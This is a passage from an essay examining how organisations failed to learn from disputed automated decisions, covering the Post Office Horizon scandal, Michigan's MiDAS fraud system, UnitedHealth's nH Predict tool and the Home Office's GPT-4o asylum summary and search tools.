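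Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that he found senior and more junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. He also found, according to *No ordinary scandal* (2025), that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew in advance that Horizon could show incorrect losses or gains. In a statement on the day of publication, the Post Office (2025) admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters".

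The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes harms ranging from liability for a small sum to wrongful imprisonment. Williams, the inquiry's chair, found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of their treatment, and another 59 told the inquiry that they had considered suicide. When the Post Office responded to the volume in *We apologise unreservedly*, compensation had passed £1.2 billion for 9,100 people, an average of about £130,000 each.

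An independent adjudicator with access to Fujitsu's log could have settled individual disputes. A count of disputes across all branches would have been just as useful, because a subpostmaster with one unexplained shortfall could not know how many others had the same problem. Until someone had checked the software, the Post Office could have marked the shortfalls Horizon reported as unreliable evidence and suspended prosecutions that depended on them.

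At first, the courts handled even the appeals one person at a time, and by early 2024 they had overturned only about a tenth of the convictions. Parliament then passed a law that quashed most of the rest together. This may have cleared a few people who had stolen money, but the alternative was to make hundreds of innocent people wait for separate hearings.

Much of the evidence about who knew what belongs in the later volumes of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report. In July 2026, the inquiry's website still had only Volume 1. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest and described even that as unlikely. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges.

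### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, often through online accounts they no longer used. If someone did not reply in time, the software could find them guilty of fraud without a human making the decision. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from their wages or tax refunds.

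People who found out in time could appeal, and most who did won. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a February 2016 state auditor's review found that appeals upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. In April 2016, the auditor found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. A successful appeal cleared only the person who filed it, and the software kept accusing others on the same grounds.

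The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and later reviewed the old cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93% of the automatic findings reviewed by then were wrong. The agency next reviewed cases that the computer had flagged but in which staff had some involvement. It had overturned 47.5% of these by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Robert Charette reported the results of the completed review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018.

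| Who made the finding | Wrong in the early results | Wrong in the completed review |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 93% of more than 20,000 cases | 85% of 40,195 cases |
| The computer, with some staff involvement | 47.5% of 14,454 cases | 44% of 22,589 cases |

The error rate was about half as high where staff were involved, but their involvement may not explain the whole difference. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so the agency's staff may have handled the ones with better evidence.

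An error rate of 44% is also far too high for accusations of fraud. In the staff cases, 72% of the agency's reversals involved averaged wages. The agency had spread a claimant's earnings over a quarter of the year instead of using the weeks in which she earned them, much as Robodebt did. A reviewer who applies the same faulty method as the software will reach the same result however carefully she reads the file, so these cases needed someone to question the method.

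The software also examined claims from long before 2013. Some of the accusations concerned claims from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Former claimants could hardly be expected to have kept records for that long.

About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to University of Michigan STPP (2024), a technology policy programme. Some of them sued the state in 2015, and the state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million. Bridge Michigan reported that a judge gave final approval 15 months later. The settlement comes to $500 for each wrongly accused person, although the money was not shared among all of them. Eligibility depended partly on when the state had first taken a person's money (Michigan Public, 2022).

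Michigan eventually suspended the automatic findings and checked old decisions, including those nobody had appealed. If it had reviewed a sample of 100 findings in the first month, it would probably have found more than 80 errors.

### Health insurers' predictions

The predictive tools used by some American health insurers are closer to the AI system in the claims office. Medicare is the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and private companies offer a version of it called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks of care in a nursing home. A tool called nH Predict, developed by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long she will need that care by comparing her case with those of about six million earlier patients.

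In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company relied on these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. Patients brought a similar suit against another insurer, Humana, the following month.

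Even if both percentages are correct, they do not show that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 refusals, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. The other 9,980 could be mostly right, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, or they could include many errors that hurt patients who were too ill to appeal. Still, an insurer that loses 18 out of 20 appeals has good reason to examine the refusals that nobody appealed.

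KFF, a health research organisation, analysed the figures that insurers across Medicare Advantage reported to the government for 2023. Insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals. Insurers overturned 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part, or just under 10% of all refusals.

For a 2022 report, reviewers for the health department's inspector general got a better estimate of mistakes by examining a sample of refusals by 15 large insurers, whether or not anyone had appealed. They estimated that 13% of refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's rules. That is far below the reversal rate on appeal, but if the rate were the same in 2023, it would still amount to hundreds of thousands of patients. Neither set of figures separates decisions made with a predictive tool from those made without one.

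In 2024, a Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but does not prove that nH Predict caused the rise.

In February 2025 the Minnesota court dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrode the state laws they relied on. It let them pursue the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because the company's policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. That allowed the families to seek internal documents about how the company used the tool. The court did not decide who really made the decisions or how often the tool was wrong.

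The plaintiffs say that nothing linked successful appeals back to the tool. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which supports patients, has described people who won an appeal and soon received another notice ending their care. If the insurer had attached the first ruling to each patient's record and required new medical evidence before another refusal, those patients would not have had to prove the same thing twice. Federal guidance from 2024 lets insurers use predictions to assist with decisions, but requires them to base any decision to end nursing home care on the individual patient's condition.

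### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other, a policy search tool, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions and policy in the applicant's country. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026, reports that both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. All asylum decision-makers received the policy search tool from July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026.

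The department had tested both in a pilot. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the search tool 37 minutes, with no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. However, the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete.

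These tools do not recommend granting or refusing asylum, so a caseworker has no recommendation to override. If she notices that a summary has left out an arrest, she can take the fact from the transcript and still decide the claim correctly. But unless she reports the error, no one else will know about it, and the tool may leave out a similar fact in the next applicant's summary.

A caseworker can report an error by email. In April, the minister then responsible told Parliament that the department had created an inbox for errors in the search tool and was setting out the same approach for summaries (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). According to another written answer, the department logs every question put to the search tool (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*). The log could help an investigation, but it does not show whether the caseworker thought the answer was wrong.

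The inbox received seven reports in four months, according to documents cited by Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Over a similar period, the Home Office's own specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them (22%). Specialists rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or raised doubts, and failed 30 of them.

The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Open Rights Group estimates that it handled about 70,000 cases in the period. If every case had a summary and 15% of the summaries were unfit for use, the share that failed the second check, the tool produced about 10,500 bad summaries, or 1,500 for each report to the inbox. This estimate is rough because the 203 summaries may not be typical, but it is strong evidence that reports to the inbox are almost useless as a measure of how often the tool fails.

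The specialists' checks can also pass a summary that leaves out important facts. The specialists score each summary on several criteria, including whether it covers the most important facts, but a summary fails only if it is factually inconsistent or not useful for getting an overview of the case. Applicants are best placed to notice an omission, but they do not see the summary. The pilot version also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, so a caseworker could not easily check it.

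Caseworkers were learning little from their mistakes even before the summary tool arrived. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the official borders inspector's report, Tuckett (2026) found few feedback loops above day-to-day operations. After a change of computer system, the Home Office could not tell its decision-making units how appeals against their decisions had ended. In a survey of 252 decision-makers, 84% thought senior managers put quantity first, and 2% thought they put quality first. Staff typically left after about 11 months, so many presumably left before learning whether their decisions survived an appeal.

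Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit and ask the inspector to investigate. The department replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It added that it regularly monitors the tools and had already committed to publishing updated evaluations. The inspector has asked the campaigners for more information but will not confirm an inspection before he publishes his plans for next year.

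The department's reply leaves some gaps. In April the minister said specialists were still testing the search tool, but his successor confirmed in August that the testing had ended, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Human decisions are also a weaker safeguard if caseworkers read less of the evidence. Norris told Parliament that they must read all of it, but the pilot measured the 23 minutes as time saved reviewing transcripts.

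Nobody has published evidence of how many asylum decisions a bad summary changed. The Home Office could find out with a blind second review of a random sample, using only the full transcripts. If the two sets of decisions rarely differed because of the summaries, the case for suspension would be much weaker.

### Why the corrections stopped at one person

In each of the three older cases, the organisation could correct one person's file without admitting anything about the others. This is often the cheapest response. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 people false demands for $2,000 each, and 1% of them appeal and win. If the agency cancels those 100 debts, it gives up $200,000. If it admits that the method is wrong, it gives up $20 million. An appeals process can therefore work for everyone who uses it and still put hardly any pressure on the agency to change.

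The small number of appeals also makes the problem hard to see in the statistics. In this example, the agency reverses only 1% of its decisions, which looks excellent. That figure would not trigger a review, but the share of appeals the agency loses would trigger one immediately, because it loses all of them. Michigan is a real example of the same warning sign, with only 8% of appealed decisions upheld.

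But the process broke down at different points. In Robodebt, the department did not apply reasoned rulings to other debts. Horizon's screens made disputes look like agreement, so much of the disagreement was lost at the start. MiDAS often accused people without making sure they knew, which kept disagreements from arising. The Home Office depends on busy staff to volunteer reports. At Kenwood High School, the correction was recorded and sent within two minutes but did not reach the police who acted on the alert. An organisation that fixed only one of these problems could still fail because of another.

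The cases are also a biased sample, because an agency that changes its method after the first few lost appeals does not attract a royal commission or a class action. They show how badly things can go when an organisation corrects individual decisions without changing its method, but not how often this happens.

### Leaders who knew

Another explanation is that leaders understood the problem and chose to continue. If so, they would have learned nothing new from a better form, inbox or dashboard.

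Robodebt is the strongest evidence for this. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the proposed use of averages did not fit the law. The tribunal's rulings were a second warning, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Claimants alleged that some of the senior officials who ran it knew it was unlawful, according to a post on the blog North Coast Voices. According to a summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the royal commission's view was that whether it could happen again depends on "the will of the government of the day".

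But an official in charge of reviews in the same department had not read a key ruling. Lawyers in one department may know that a practice is unlawful while managers in another do not, and some managers may prefer not to ask. The public evidence about individuals is also incomplete, because the commission put its referrals of them in a sealed section. Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, called for the release of that section in March 2026, after the national anti-corruption commission had finished its own investigation.

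Williams's phrase about Horizon, "knew or at the least should have known", covers both explanations. A manager who should have known but didn't might have acted if someone had shown her the error log and a count of disputed shortfalls, but one who knew would have needed someone else to stop her. The later volumes of the inquiry may distinguish the two more clearly.

The evidence about Michigan is mostly about motive. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. This growth gave officials a reason not to ask why the computer was finding so much fraud, but it does not prove that they knew most of the findings were false. The case against UnitedHealth also includes an allegation about motive, that the company counted on few patients appealing, but no court has tested it.

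The rival explanation is probably right about part of what happened in Australia, and perhaps in the Post Office. Records of disagreement can still be useful, because a manager named as the recipient of a dated report cannot later claim that nobody told her. This might deter some managers from ignoring reports, although others might respond by discouraging them.

When leaders already know about a disagreement, it has to reach someone they do not control. Michigan's state auditor could publish the results of appeals even if the agency objected. In Australia, an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the legal argument public, but only the department had a reason to bring one, because people who had won at the first tier had nothing to appeal. A claims office could tell its regulator what share of appeals it loses, and let the head of internal audit suspend refusals without the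 consent of the manager who bought the system.
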